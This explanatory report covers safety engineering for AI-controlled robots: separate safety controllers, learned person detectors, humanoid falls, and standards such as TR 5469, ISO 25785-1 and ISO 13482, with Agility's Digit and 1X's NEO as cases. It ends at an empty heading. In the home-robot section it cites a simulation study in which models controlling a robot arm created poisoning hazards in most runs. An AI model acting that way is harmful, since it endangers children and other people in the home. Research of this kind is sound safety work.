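Simulators can produce three million hours much faster, and TR 5469 recommends them for dangerous or expensive tests. It also recommends including rare but serious events more often than they really occur, which makes each simulated hour more informative. But the result applies only to the people and kitchens in the simulation. TR 5469 warns that any statistical limit on the error rate depends on the test data being similar enough to real use. Makers also can't oversample accidents that nobody has thought of.

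### A separate system that can stop the robot

Robot makers usually accept that the learned model will make mistakes, so they put a simpler safety controller between it and people. When a robot fetches a mug, the VLA proposes the movements, while the safety controller runs on separate electronics and reads its own sensors. Encoders in the joints measure the arm's actual speed, and a laser scanner or another sensor measures how far away people are.

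Many times a second, the safety controller compares the arm's speed and its distance from people with fixed limits. It can do this without any information about the task, such as whether the robot is fetching a mug. If the arm is moving too fast or someone is too close, the controller brakes the arm or cuts the power, and the VLA's output cannot prevent this. This is called a protective stop, and the robot can resume afterwards.

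Only the safety controller, its sensors and the brakes now have to meet Performance Level d, and engineers can specify, duplicate and test these parts. The company can update the vision-language-action model every week without recalculating the parts' failure rate, as long as the arm, its loads and its stopping time stay within the limits the engineers assumed.

The VLA's behaviour still matters somewhat, because it affects how often the safety function is needed. According to DGUV, a Category 2 design must either test itself at least 100 times as often as the safety function is needed, or test itself when the function is needed and still prevent the harm. If the VLA triggers ten protective stops an hour, the first option requires a self-test at least every 3.6 seconds.

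A safety system can also correct a movement without stopping it. Control engineers do this with barrier functions, which TR 5469 describes as a way to keep a machine inside a safe region. Let h be the distance between the robot and a person minus the minimum distance allowed. The robot is safe while h is positive, and the controller enforces

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α sets how quickly the robot may use up the remaining distance. If the person is standing still and α is 2 per second, the robot can approach at up to 1 m/s when h is half a metre, but at only 0.2 m/s when h is 10 centimetres. If the VLA asks for 0.5 m/s at that point, the filter reduces it to 0.2. If it asks for 0.1, the filter changes nothing. The guarantee depends on measuring h correctly, and on a robot that can slow down as quickly as the formula requires.

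Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a test of such a layer for the Japanese company Hitachi. A simulated arm trained by trial and error moved a workpiece while a worker entered its space in different ways. The researchers surrounded the learned controller with several protective measures and ran 10,000 scenarios. Every measure made the robot safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. Fraunhofer IKS doesn't publish the rates in this account. Even if no run had been unsafe, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, so the test supports the design but falls far short of the evidence needed for PL d.

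The safety layer sometimes stepped in when the arm would have finished safely without it, but Fraunhofer IKS considered the lost productivity acceptable. TR 5469, however, warns that simple limits can restrict a learned controller so much that it behaves like the limiter, which removes the reason for using a learned controller.

### NVIDIA Halos

The most prominent commercial version is Halos for Robotics, which the chip company NVIDIA (2026) announced in June and called the industry's first full-stack safety system for robots run by AI. It combines a computer called IGX Thor, a link between the computer and sensors, and software called Halos OS. Part of the software uses AI agents and cameras mounted around a building to change how robots behave. This could cover a robot's blind spots in a warehouse, but few homes will have the cameras.

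Agility, the first customer, is building the computer and the core software into the system that detects people around Digit. Claims Journal reports that Digit 5 uses AI algorithms and new sensors to detect people, and that it can stop or sit down to avoid a collision.

NVIDIA cites more than 18,600 engineering years of work on safety for self-driving cars, but its announcement gives no performance level or dangerous-failure rate for the robot system. In June, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the computer, the software and the sensor link to see whether they were ready for certification. Another German company, TÜV SÜD, had already inspected the chip and the core software against ISO 26262, but that standard is for road vehicles.

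NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory that prepares customers' products for certification. An American accreditation board has approved the laboratory's competence and impartiality, and outside bodies issue the final certificates. Those bodies should still look closely at the laboratory's results, because NVIDIA has a commercial interest in products that use its hardware.

NVIDIA markets Halos as a single architecture for AI computing and safety. Combining them probably saves weight, wiring and money, but makes it harder to show that the safety functions are independent. If the VLA and the safety software share a chip, the maker has to demonstrate that an overloaded or crashed VLA can't delay a stop. TR 5469 mentions a hypervisor, software that keeps programs on one computer separate, as a way to do this. NVIDIA may have solved the problem, but a press release isn't enough evidence that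 it has.

### What a separate system misses

A separate safety system can act only on what it measures. If it measures only speed, force and distance, it will let a slow robot hand someone a knife with the blade pointing at them, because the danger depends on what the object is and how it is held. Engineers could add a temperature sensor to the gripper or a rule against carrying open cups, but these measures would help only with hazards that someone has listed.

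Another weakness is that the system may stop the robot too often. If someone cooking comes within the protective distance 40 times an hour and the robot pauses for 15 seconds each time, it loses ten minutes of every hour, and its owner will probably look for a way to shorten the distance. Factory workers have the same temptation, so ISO 13849-1 now requires designers to minimise people's motives for defeating a safety function, as DGUV reports. The maker can lock the settings, but it also has a reason to ship looser ones, because reviewers will complain about a robot that keeps stopping. Raising the performance level, even to PL e, doesn't solve this, because it makes the safety function more reliable but doesn't correct a badly chosen distance.

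Stopping isn't always safe either, since a two-legged robot that loses power can fall on someone.

### When the person detector is learned

A safety laser scanner detects an obstacle without identifying it. This makes it easy to test, and it works well in a warehouse aisle that should be empty. In a kitchen, it may treat a chair leg like a human leg, so the robot would keep stopping for furniture. Many scanners also sweep a flat plane near the floor, so they would miss a hand reaching across the counter.

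A camera with a neural network can tell a chair from a child, but then the safety function is itself learned, and the problem of the three million hours is back. The task is at least narrower than controlling a robot. A person detector has a clear right answer for each image, and the maker can freeze it while the VLA keeps changing, so evidence can accumulate over several VLA updates. (EU law has special rules for independent assessment of learned safety functions, covered later.)

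Adding a second learned detector in parallel helps less than adding a second relay, because neural networks trained on the same images tend to miss the same unusual-looking people. TR 5469 recommends making the detectors as different as possible, with separate teams, training data, sensors and hardware. A camera-based detector and a radar are likely to fail in different situations, though steam or clutter might still interfere with either.

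TR 5469 also includes a scheme for judging how much concern a use of AI warrants, based on what the AI does and how well engineers can check it. The scheme is set out in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition.

| What the AI does | Usage level | If existing standards fully cover the AI (Class I) | If extra methods can fill the gaps (Class II) | If no known methods are enough (Class III) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
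| Works inside the safety function, or helps engineers develop it | A or B | Use existing standards | Add suitable requirements | No known solution |
| Is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | C | Use existing standards | Add suitable requirements | No known solution |
| Is outside it and cannot affect it | D | Use existing standards | Use existing standards | Use existing standards |

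These AI classes are unrelated to the Class I and Class II robots in ISO 10218-1. Under TR 5469, deep-learning models are expected to fall mostly into AI Class II or III. A person detector that uses a learned model and can trigger a stop is at level A. At this level, learning is assumed to end before the robot goes into use.

A VLA behind a separate safety system may belong at level C in TR 5469, though it looks like level D. TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a VLA does this every time it swings an arm towards someone. If it belongs at level C and in Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough, according to TR 5469. Makers can reasonably argue that the VLA's behaviour makes no difference because the safety system is designed for frequent stops, but they have to support this with evidence about how often the stops happen.

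An older technical report, ISO (2021), covers machine learning in machinery only if the learned part acts within specific limits. It excludes machinery designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects, as well as safety systems that use AI. The report might cover a VLA limited by a speed cap, but it would not cover the AI that detects people around Digit.

TR 5469 offers only guidance, but ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, are writing a successor, TS 22440, with binding requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as setting requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions around AI, and for AI that helps design safety functions. Engineers are supposed to use Part 1 with existing functional-safety standards. Part 3 will contain worked examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*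 lists Part 3 as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so its contents could still change.

Jelizaveta Konstantinova, a robotics specialist who wrote about the draft for the IET, a British engineering institution, says it combines fault analysis, testing and statistical assessment with stated confidence levels. It also includes an AI monitor that checks for declining performance while the system is in use, and supervision that lets people step in. Monitoring is sensible because a system that detects people can become less accurate when its surroundings change. But if the monitor takes a week to flag poor detection, it cannot protect people the robot misses in the meantime.

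### Safety cases

If nobody can test a learned system to a fixed failure rate, its maker can instead write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. British offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases since the 1990s, and UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, also requires one.

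For the robot with the mug, the main claim might be that it won't seriously injure anyone in a home without small children. The maker would divide this into smaller claims. One is that the arm can't hit anyone too hard, supported by the force measurements and the PL d rating of the speed limit. Another is that the robot won't scald anyone, which the maker might support with a gripper that fits only lidded cups, a temperature sensor, and trials of how often the VLA refuses to carry an open pot.

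This lets the maker use evidence from the learned model without claiming that the model meets PL d. If trials show that the VLA misses one open pot in 200, the maker can ask whether the temperature sensor catches enough of the missed pots, and whether the two fail in the same situations. A performance level alone isn't enough for this, because it measures the reliability of a function already chosen, not whether the list of functions is complete.

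This flexibility is also the main objection to safety cases. Whether a product is "acceptably safe" is open to argument in a way that PL d's limit of one dangerous failure in a million per hour is not, and the person making the argument usually works for the company that wants to sell the product. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

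A good reviewer for a home robot would therefore start by looking for what the safety argument leaves out. If it excludes small children, the reviewer should ask what happens when grandchildren visit. The maker also has to check the argument again after every VLA update. The force measurements will probably still be valid, but the figure of one open pot in 200 came from the old model and may not hold for the new one.

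## Robots that fall when they are switched off

Engineers usually make a dangerous machine safe by cutting its power. A saw blade spins down, and an industrial arm freezes because its brakes clamp shut when the current stops. But a two-legged robot is dynamically stable, meaning it stays upright only while its motors balance it. Without power, its knees fold and it can fall onto people or objects nearby.

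Brakes in the joints would not solve this. They could lock the robot's joints in place, but it would stay upright only if its centre of mass were above its feet and it had stopped moving. A robot in mid-stride often meets neither condition. Switching the robot off can therefore injure someone even when a separate safety controller is right to overrule the vision-language-action (VLA) model.

### The energy of a fall

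Take a 35 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the floor. If it falls flat, gravity releases

E = mgh = 35 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 240 joules.

ISO/TS 15066 limits the force of a brief blow to the chest to 280 newtons (N). At a stiffness of 25 N/mm, that corresponds to only about 1.6 joules, so the fall releases about 150 times as much energy. This rough comparison overstates the danger to someone standing nearby, because only part of the energy reaches them: the robot hits them partway through its fall, and both bodies keep moving after the blow.

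A better estimate treats the robot as a stiff, uniform pole 1.4 metres tall that pivots about its feet. When it has tilted by an angle θ, it has released mgh(1 − cos θ) of energy, which is 32 joules at 30 degrees. The top of the pole is then 1.2 metres above the floor, roughly level with an adult's chest, and moving at about 2.3 m/s. A pole's effective mass at its tip is a third of its total mass, or 11.7 kg. In the collision model that engineers use for robot arms, the chest absorbs about 25 joules, 16 times the energy limit. The force is about 1,100 N, four times the force limit. The multiples differ because energy rises with the square of force.

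The pole takes about a second to fall that far from a two-degree lean. An alert adult could step away in time, but someone facing the other way might not. Real robots fall differently from poles. A robot whose legs go limp crumples and lands closer to its feet, while one that loses power as it walks keeps some of its forward speed.

A toddler sitting on the floor is in more danger, because the robot hits them near the end of its fall, when it is moving fastest. The robot may then stay on top of them. It weighs 343 N, and about 41% of that weight resting on an adult's chest would reach the clamping limit of 140 N.

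Bigger robots are more dangerous when they fall. 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) lists Agility's latest Digit at 129 kg and 1.81 metres tall. If its centre of mass is at half its height, a fall releases about 1,150 joules. The robot can also drop its load, which at the maximum of 22.7 kg releases about another 220 joules in a one-metre fall.

### Getting down safely

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 keeps the motors powered while the machine comes to a controlled halt, then cuts the power. Category 2 halts the machine and leaves the power on.

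For a humanoid, a Category 1 stop can mean sitting or kneeling before the power goes off, which removes most of the height it could fall from. But the legs, battery, joint sensors and balance software all have to work for another second or two, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop. A robot arm's brakes can hold it in place even if its software has crashed, but a humanoid with a broken knee motor has no such backup. The balance controller also becomes part of the safety function. Many makers train it by trial and error in simulation, so they again have to show that a learned component is reliable enough.

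Another option is a Category 2 stop, which here means stopping the arms and leaving the legs balancing. This suits the common case where nothing is broken but somebody has come too close. The feet can still move, though, so if someone bumps into the robot, it may step on them to keep its balance. IEC 60204-1 also requires an emergency stop to end with the power off, so a humanoid still needs a way to lower itself safely before that happens.

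Wheels avoid most of the problem, because a robot with a wide, heavy base stays upright without power. Claims Journal describes humanoids with legs as less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels. A wheeled robot can still tip over if it holds a heavy box high on a ramp, and one that balances on two wheels falls without power just as a walking robot does. The main argument for legs in a warehouse is that a narrow robot can reach high shelves in a tight aisle. The case for legs is stronger in homes with stairs, but a fall could also do the most harm there.

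Makers can also build smaller robots. If a robot keeps its proportions, its mass shrinks with the cube of its height and the energy of its fall with the fourth power, so a robot half as tall releases a sixteenth of the energy. To get down to 1.6 joules, however, the 35 kg robot would have to shrink to about 40 centimetres and 0.8 kg, the size of a toy and too small to be useful. Padding also helps, by spreading the blow and absorbing some of it.

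The remaining option is to keep people out of the area where the robot could land. A robot 1.8 metres tall can reach any point within about 1.8 metres of its feet, and further if its arms are raised. If someone could walk towards it at 1.6 m/s for one second before noticing the fall, the zone needs a radius of 3.4 metres, which gives it an area of 36 square metres. Few kitchens are that large, and it is about twice the area of the "10-by-20" plexiglass enclosure (presumably in feet) that Agility's Daniel Diez considers impractical for every robot in a warehouse. Unlike a fixed enclosure, however, a zone that moves with the robot frees the floor once the robot has passed.

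### ISO 25785-1

Researchers have done more on falls than standards writers have. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found recent work on controllers that cope with hardware failures and falls, but found that key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

In spring 2025 MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, invited comments on a proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1. According to the proposal, ISO had no safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots, published or in development. ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks, excludes them. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply to factories. ISO has since drafted another standard for industrial mobile robots, which also excludes self-balancing ones because ISO 25785-1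 is meant to cover them.

The new standard applies to any industrial mobile robot with "actively controlled stability", ISO's term for robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. It covers robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms, including four-legged ones. Agility proposed the standard, and Melonie Wise, then at the company, said in Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* that it avoided the word "humanoid" because the term can be vague.

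The draft is meant to cover all significant hazards of these robots, both in their intended use and in misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. That would have to include falls after a power cut, a push or a slip. It excludes some conditions, including freezers, explosive atmospheres and dangerous loads such as molten metal. ISO's summary gives no limit on the energy of a fall or the time a robot may take to sit down, and these limits would largely determine how much the standard protects people.

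The standard also covers only "industrial environments", meaning workplaces that the public cannot freely enter, so it won't apply to homes or to stages like the one where XPeng's Iron fell over. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A robot that switches between autonomy and teleoperation is probably still covered, because the operator doesn't have sole control. Part 1 deals only with the robot, and Part 2 will deal with installing it. Much of the danger depends on the installation, including how close the walkways are and whether the floor gets wet, so Part 1 alone will leave the employer to manage much of the danger.

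By June 2026 the document was a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning ISO had begun collecting comments from the committee's members. It still needed a wider vote among ISO's national members and final approval. Any later progress is unconfirmed. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, a company in the working group, dates the start of the work to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. A European version is being developed in parallel, and DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* gives its start date as 9 January 2026.

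Agility also helps lead the working group. Companies often write the standards for their own products, and few people know more about falling humanoids than Agility's engineers. Other members should still check that the requirements don't just describe what Digit already does.

### The IEEE study group

A study group at the IEEE, an international engineering association, looked at what standards humanoids need beyond this one. More than 60 experts contributed to its framework, according to Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website. The group identified gaps in three areas.

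One area is classification, since engineers have no agreed definition of a humanoid and a standard needs to specify which machines it covers. Another is stability, because the usual tip-over test is meant for machines that stand still on a fixed base and doesn't work for a robot that is constantly moving to keep its balance. The group wants measures and repeatable tests that would let buyers compare robots' balance. The third area is how people and humanoids interact, including how a robot shows what it is about to do. People may assume that a machine with a face and hands can see them and will react as a person would.

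Stability work is the most urgent of these. Without an agreed test, a maker can truthfully advertise that its robot recovers from a push, and buyers can't tell how hard the push was.

### Agility's Digit

Agility has dealt with this problem for longer than most companies, sometimes in public. In 2023, one of its Digit robots collapsed while stacking boxes at the ProMat trade show, and the video spread widely, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics share their thoughts on falling bots*.

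Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that by its third generation, the Digit robot's only functional safety measure was a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this introduced a new hazard because the robot fell if communication with it failed.

Agility next gave Digit an onboard safety controller and a Category 1 stop, both announced on Business Wire in March 2025. Heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that when someone presses the emergency stop, the motors stay powered until Digit can stop without falling over. Digit does the same if it loses communication. Automation World reports that the onboard controller provides safety functions at performance level d, the level most industrial robots need.

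Even so, Agility kept every Digit at customers' sites behind barriers. According to New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), this was because the robot could not detect people. The same tracker dates Digit's field inspection to November 2025, when a private laboratory recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, evaluated the robot at an e-commerce warehouse. Such inspections cover mechanical hazards, electric shock and how people interact with the machine.

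Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* acknowledges that these inspections are specific to one site, but also calls Digit "regulatory-approved". That goes too far, because OSHA recognises the laboratories and does not approve the robots. The inspection is good evidence that Digit was acceptable at that warehouse with its barriers in place, but hardly any evidence about Digit without them.

On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work without barriers. When its detection system, built on NVIDIA hardware and software, detects someone nearby, Digit 5 can stop, sit down or move out of the way. It gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Launches Digit 5*, reports that an independent safety controller backs up the detection system. In October, Agility announced a partnership with FORT Robotics, which makes safety equipment for robots.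 Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot immediately, and systems that give Digit information beyond what its own sensors collect.

Agility says Digit 5 shares a space with people "at a safe distance", though press coverage often describes it as working right beside them. The launch coverage doesn't give that distance. Suppose Digit 5 takes 0.2 seconds to detect someone and two seconds to sit. A person walking towards it covers 3.5 metres in that time, and the robot could fall another 1.8 metres in their direction, so it would have to start reacting when they were 5.3 metres away. Someone who stepped out from behind a rack two metres away would reach it before it had finished sitting. Sensors mounted around the building could help if they cover the area behind the rack.

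Agility has also tested Digit 5's balance by suddenly removing the floor under it. The robot took a corrective step and kept hold of its load, according to a machine-written summary on the site that published Le Fil Robotique's *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes, batteries et améliorations* (2026). Better balance should make falls rarer, but it doesn't help once the motors have no power.

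Announcements about Digit mix completed checks with plans, so it is worth separating them.

| Item | Who has checked it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Digit at one e-commerce site | An OSHA-recognised laboratory that Agility does not name | Passed in November 2025, for that site only |
| Earlier Digit's safety controller at performance level d | Agility reports the level | No public certificate identified |
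| Digit 5's detection of people | Agility and NVIDIA plan checks at NVIDIA's laboratory, then certification by an outside body | No certificate announced |
| CE marking, for sale in Europe | Agility is responsible for obtaining it | A goal, according to Le Fil Robotique |
| ISO 25785-1 | Nobody can yet certify a robot to it | Unpublished |

Quartz (2026) reports that the checks at NVIDIA's laboratory will cover Digit's software, AI and cybersecurity. The standards include ISO 13849 and TR 5469. Passing the checks would be useful preparation, but the outside certificate matters more.

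Agility has already delayed Digit 5. In August, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reported a plan to send the first units to customers in December 2026 and expand after collecting safety data. By the September launch, early access was planned for the first half or middle of 2027, with general sales late that year. On 11 November, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) still described Digit 5 as in development. It would be a good sign if Agility delayed the robot for safety work, but it may have had other reasons.

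Agility's filing with US financial regulators projects about 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). If Agility meets that projection and ISO keeps to its schedule, hundreds of 129 kg robots will be walking around workplaces before ISO publishes a standard for robots that can fall over.

Buyers of Digit 5 will have to rely on Agility's evidence. Damion Shelton, Agility's co-founder, told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data" (Shelton, 2026, *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*). The most useful data would be how often Digit 5 falls, how often it fails to sit when it should, and how far away it reliably detects a person. Agility could start by publishing how many times earlier Digits fell during their 65,000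 hours of operation.

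## Standards for robots in the home

When a factory installs a robot, an integrator measures the site, decides where people may walk and sets the robot's speed to match. In a home, the owner unpacks the robot, connects it to Wi-Fi and gives it a task such as tidying the kitchen. ISO's April 2026 working draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. Service robots can have users of any age or ability.

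### Children, pets and owners

Children don't behave the way engineers assume people will. The robot arm in the earlier separation example needed 1.42 metres to stop safely if a person approached at 1.6 m/s, but it would need 2.12 metres if a child ran towards it at 3 m/s. Children may also hang on a robot's arm or push a finger into a gap too narrow for an adult's. Crawling babies and sleeping dogs are at the height of a robot's feet.

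An adult can cause an accident with a sensible request. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can move without hitting anything and still drag the pitcher off the table. An integrator might notice the cord on a site visit, but it might not have been there that day.

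Owners may also cancel a task partway through, but Tsai and colleagues point out that cancelling doesn't undo what the robot has already done. If someone calls the robot upstairs while it is cooking, it has to turn off the burner first, and if it is carrying soup, it has to put the soup down. Tidying can be dangerous too. In simulated tests in *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models controlling a robot arm created a hazard in 61.1% of runs with poisoning risks, such as medicine placed within a child's reach.

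### ISO 13482

The main international standard for home robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, whose current edition was published in 2014. It covers in particular mobile servant robots, which travel around and handle objects or exchange information; physical assistant robots, which include exoskeletons and powered walking aids; and person carriers, which transport people. A home humanoid is a mobile servant robot. The standard excludes toys, medical devices, flying robots and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h.

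The standard covers hazards including batteries, shapes that can cut or trap people, noise and heat, loss of stability, collisions, worn parts and navigation errors. One clause of about a page deals with "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions", while hazards from the robot's motion take up about eight pages.

The standard already covered many of the problems of a generalist robot. Makers must consider wrong decisions by the robot, differences in users' knowledge and physical condition, uncertainty about the objects it will handle, and people or pets that jump in front of it. *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from the British standards body BSI, explains that makers have to reduce the chance of a wrong decision and also limit the harm if the robot makes one. The guide gives the example of a person carrier that checks whether the passenger is properly seated before it moves.

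An engineer can test a check on a robot's decision when that decision is written down and has a right answer. A vision-language-action (VLA) model has no written list of decisions, and it may make a new one in every short sequence of movements. It is more practical to limit the harm from a blow by the robot's arm than from a pan of hot oil.

The 2014 edition covers users "irrespective of age or capability", but it was published without internationally agreed limits for pain or injury in collisions. It leaves fuller figures for children, older people and pregnant women to future editions. Makers also have to consider whether the figures in two companion standards suit children and older people. One of those standards gives the speeds at which people approach machines. In *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots meant to support people's wellbeing, participants wanted makers to test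 on a diverse cross-section of people. This would be hard for contact forces, because few ethics committees would let researchers press a probe against toddlers to find the force that causes pain.

### The revision

ISO members voted between August and November 2024 on *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft second edition of the standard. The draft covers professional as well as personal service robots. It drops the clauses on person carriers, adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts, and gives wearable robots their own chapter. A binding annex sets performance requirements for safety functions. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers have their own standards, but the draft applies to a robot with several uses if any of them is within its scope, so it would cover a humanoid that vacuums and also fetches drinks.

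The clause on autonomous decisions is still about a page long, with headings for safe design, safeguards, information for users and testing, like the clauses on most other hazards. The draft also limits its scope "primarily to human safety", whereas the 2014 edition included pets and property where appropriate. This change seems worse for homes with dogs, although a robot that reliably avoids toddlers will probably avoid most dogs too.

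ISO registered the final draft of the revised ISO 13482 for approval on 24 July 2025. In August 2026 the 2014 edition was still ISO's published version. The testing company Intertek already calls the revision "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but the revision's publication is unconfirmed. The final text may differ from the 2024 draft.

### UL 3300

The North American counterpart began in 2020, when UL (2020), an American safety organisation, issued test requirements for "service, communication, information, education and entertainment" robots. They covered movement, fire and electric shock, "external manipulation", the types of user and the robot's surroundings. In 2021, staff from the US consumer-product regulator attended meetings where a task group reviewed a list of robots and decided which to include (Dayal, 2021, *CPSC Staff Meeting Log*). UL Standards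 & Engagement published the full standard, *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots*, in May 2024.

UL 3300 covers a product's robotic function and supplements the standards for its other functions, so a robot with a built-in kettle would also have to meet the requirements for kettles. Robots must cause no danger in normal use or foreseeable misuse, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces*. Applied strictly, this requirement is very demanding for a generalist robot, because a tester can foresee a great many bad commands.

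It is less clear how well UL 3300 fits a humanoid in a private home. UL's 2020 announcement described the requirements as covering consumer robots, but ANSI's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025) describes the scope as including commercial robots that need no trained person while they operate. The examples in UL Standards & Engagement's *UL 3300 Helps Account for the Safety of People With Disabilities* (2025) are restaurants, grocery stores and banks. Like homes, these places have untrained visitors, but they also have staff who can press a stop button.

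### What a certificate leaves untested

Certification is good at finding overheating batteries, exposed wires, finger traps and robots that tip over when loaded. According to BSI, a technical report that accompanies ISO 13482 has test methods for physical hazards, endurance, static stability and the reliability of autonomous decisions. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Application of ISO 13482* describes a second report, which includes example risk assessments for high-risk and low-risk servant robots. UL Solutions, UL's testing business, certifies robots to ISO 13482 and UL 3300. It lists functional safety among its other services, so buyers should check whether a certificate covers the reliability of the safety functions.

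Tests of a learned controller's decisions provide much weaker evidence of safety than tests of a robot's wiring. Suppose a robot fetches objects 300 times in a laboratory without making a dangerous decision. The true rate of dangerous decisions could still be as high as 1%, which at 20 tasks a day would mean about one every five days. Most of them might hurt nobody, but that rate would be unacceptable for a robot carrying hot drinks around children.

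The software changes after the test. According to The Robot Report, 1X, the maker of the home humanoid NEO, expects the robot to gain abilities with every update. If a laboratory tested a robot in January and the maker updated its model every month, the results for the battery and finger gaps would still hold in December, but the 300 fetching trials would have tested a model that no customer still used.

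The maker should repeat the 300 trials before each update, because running them in a simulator takes few resources. But repeating old tests doesn't cover new abilities. If the robot couldn't use a stove in January, the January tests won't include one, and a later update that teaches it to cook will create hazards nobody has assessed. A sensible certificate would therefore list the tasks it covers, and the maker would keep any new task switched off until somebody had tested it.

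A certificate can also matter in law. According to BSI, people in Britain can report a company for misrepresentation if it falsely claims to follow ISO 13482, and a court could use the standard as a benchmark after an accident.

### The 1X NEO

Few home robots with arms are available to test any of this. In May 2026 The Gadgeteer counted three home robots that it considered truly available in the United States. They were NEO, which was open for pre-order, Amazon's Astro, a small wheeled robot with a screen, and Labrador's Retriever, a motorised shelf that was going mainly to care providers. NEO is therefore the most useful case for a generalist robot, even though it isn't the most widely delivered home robot.

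NEO has a soft polymer lattice under a washable cover. Its motors move the joints by pulling on cords called tendons. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that its hands have touch sensing and force control, which should help it hold a glass without breaking it. *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) lists the maker's other figures, which can be used to make some rough safety estimates.

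| Feature | 1X's figure | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Height and weight | 1.68 m, 30 kg | A fall on level ground releases about 250 joules if the centre of mass is at half its height |
| Walking speed | 1.4 m/s | About as fast as an adult walks |
| Top running speed | 6.2 m/s | 22 km/h, above the 20 km/h limit of ISO 13482's scope |
| Load on one arm | 8 kg | About 80 newtons (N) just to hold the load |
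| Maximum lift | 70 kg | About 690 N, nearly five times the clamping limit for a hand |
| Battery | 842 watt-hours, about four hours | It may run out of power in the middle of a task |

The running speed is probably a theoretical maximum. Mchunu found little independent evidence that NEO can sustain it, and *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes the robot as slow. 1X could easily cap the speed, since a home robot doesn't need to run. The lifting figure matters more because it shows that a light robot can still be strong.

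Independent reports describe 1X's NEO as less autonomous than 1X does. A 1X press release describes NEO as able to generate and carry out actions "across countless scenarios". In October 2026, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it. The Robot Report more precisely describes a division of work in which NEO opens doors and fetches things, and owners schedule an operator for chores it doesn't know. The International Federation of Robotics found that most current humanoid applications are specialised and often need teleoperation, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

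Remote operators probably make 1X's NEO robot safer at first. A person knows that a kettle is hot and that a toddler may grab it. But the operator sees only what the cameras show. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a robot walking at 1.4 m/s covers 42 centimetres before the operator can see that a child has stepped in front of it. Hours of safe teleoperation are evidence about the operators and the hardware, not the model that will later take over, so 1X should report autonomous and teleoperated hours separately.

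Owners can also set "no-go" zones for NEO. 1X presents these as a privacy feature, but they could also keep the robot off the stairs or out of a nursery if something more reliable than the learned model enforces them.

1X promised the first home deliveries of its NEO robot for 2026. In October Mchunu still described NEO as available for pre-order, and deliveries to paying customers are unconfirmed, so there is no solid record of how it behaves in their homes. It is also unconfirmed whether NEO is certified under ISO 13482 or UL 3300, and which tasks 1X forbids. Abdullahi reports in *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* that 1X eventually wants NEO to help older and disabled people but is still refining those uses. That caution is sensible, because the pain studies have the least data on these people.

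### How far a soft body helps

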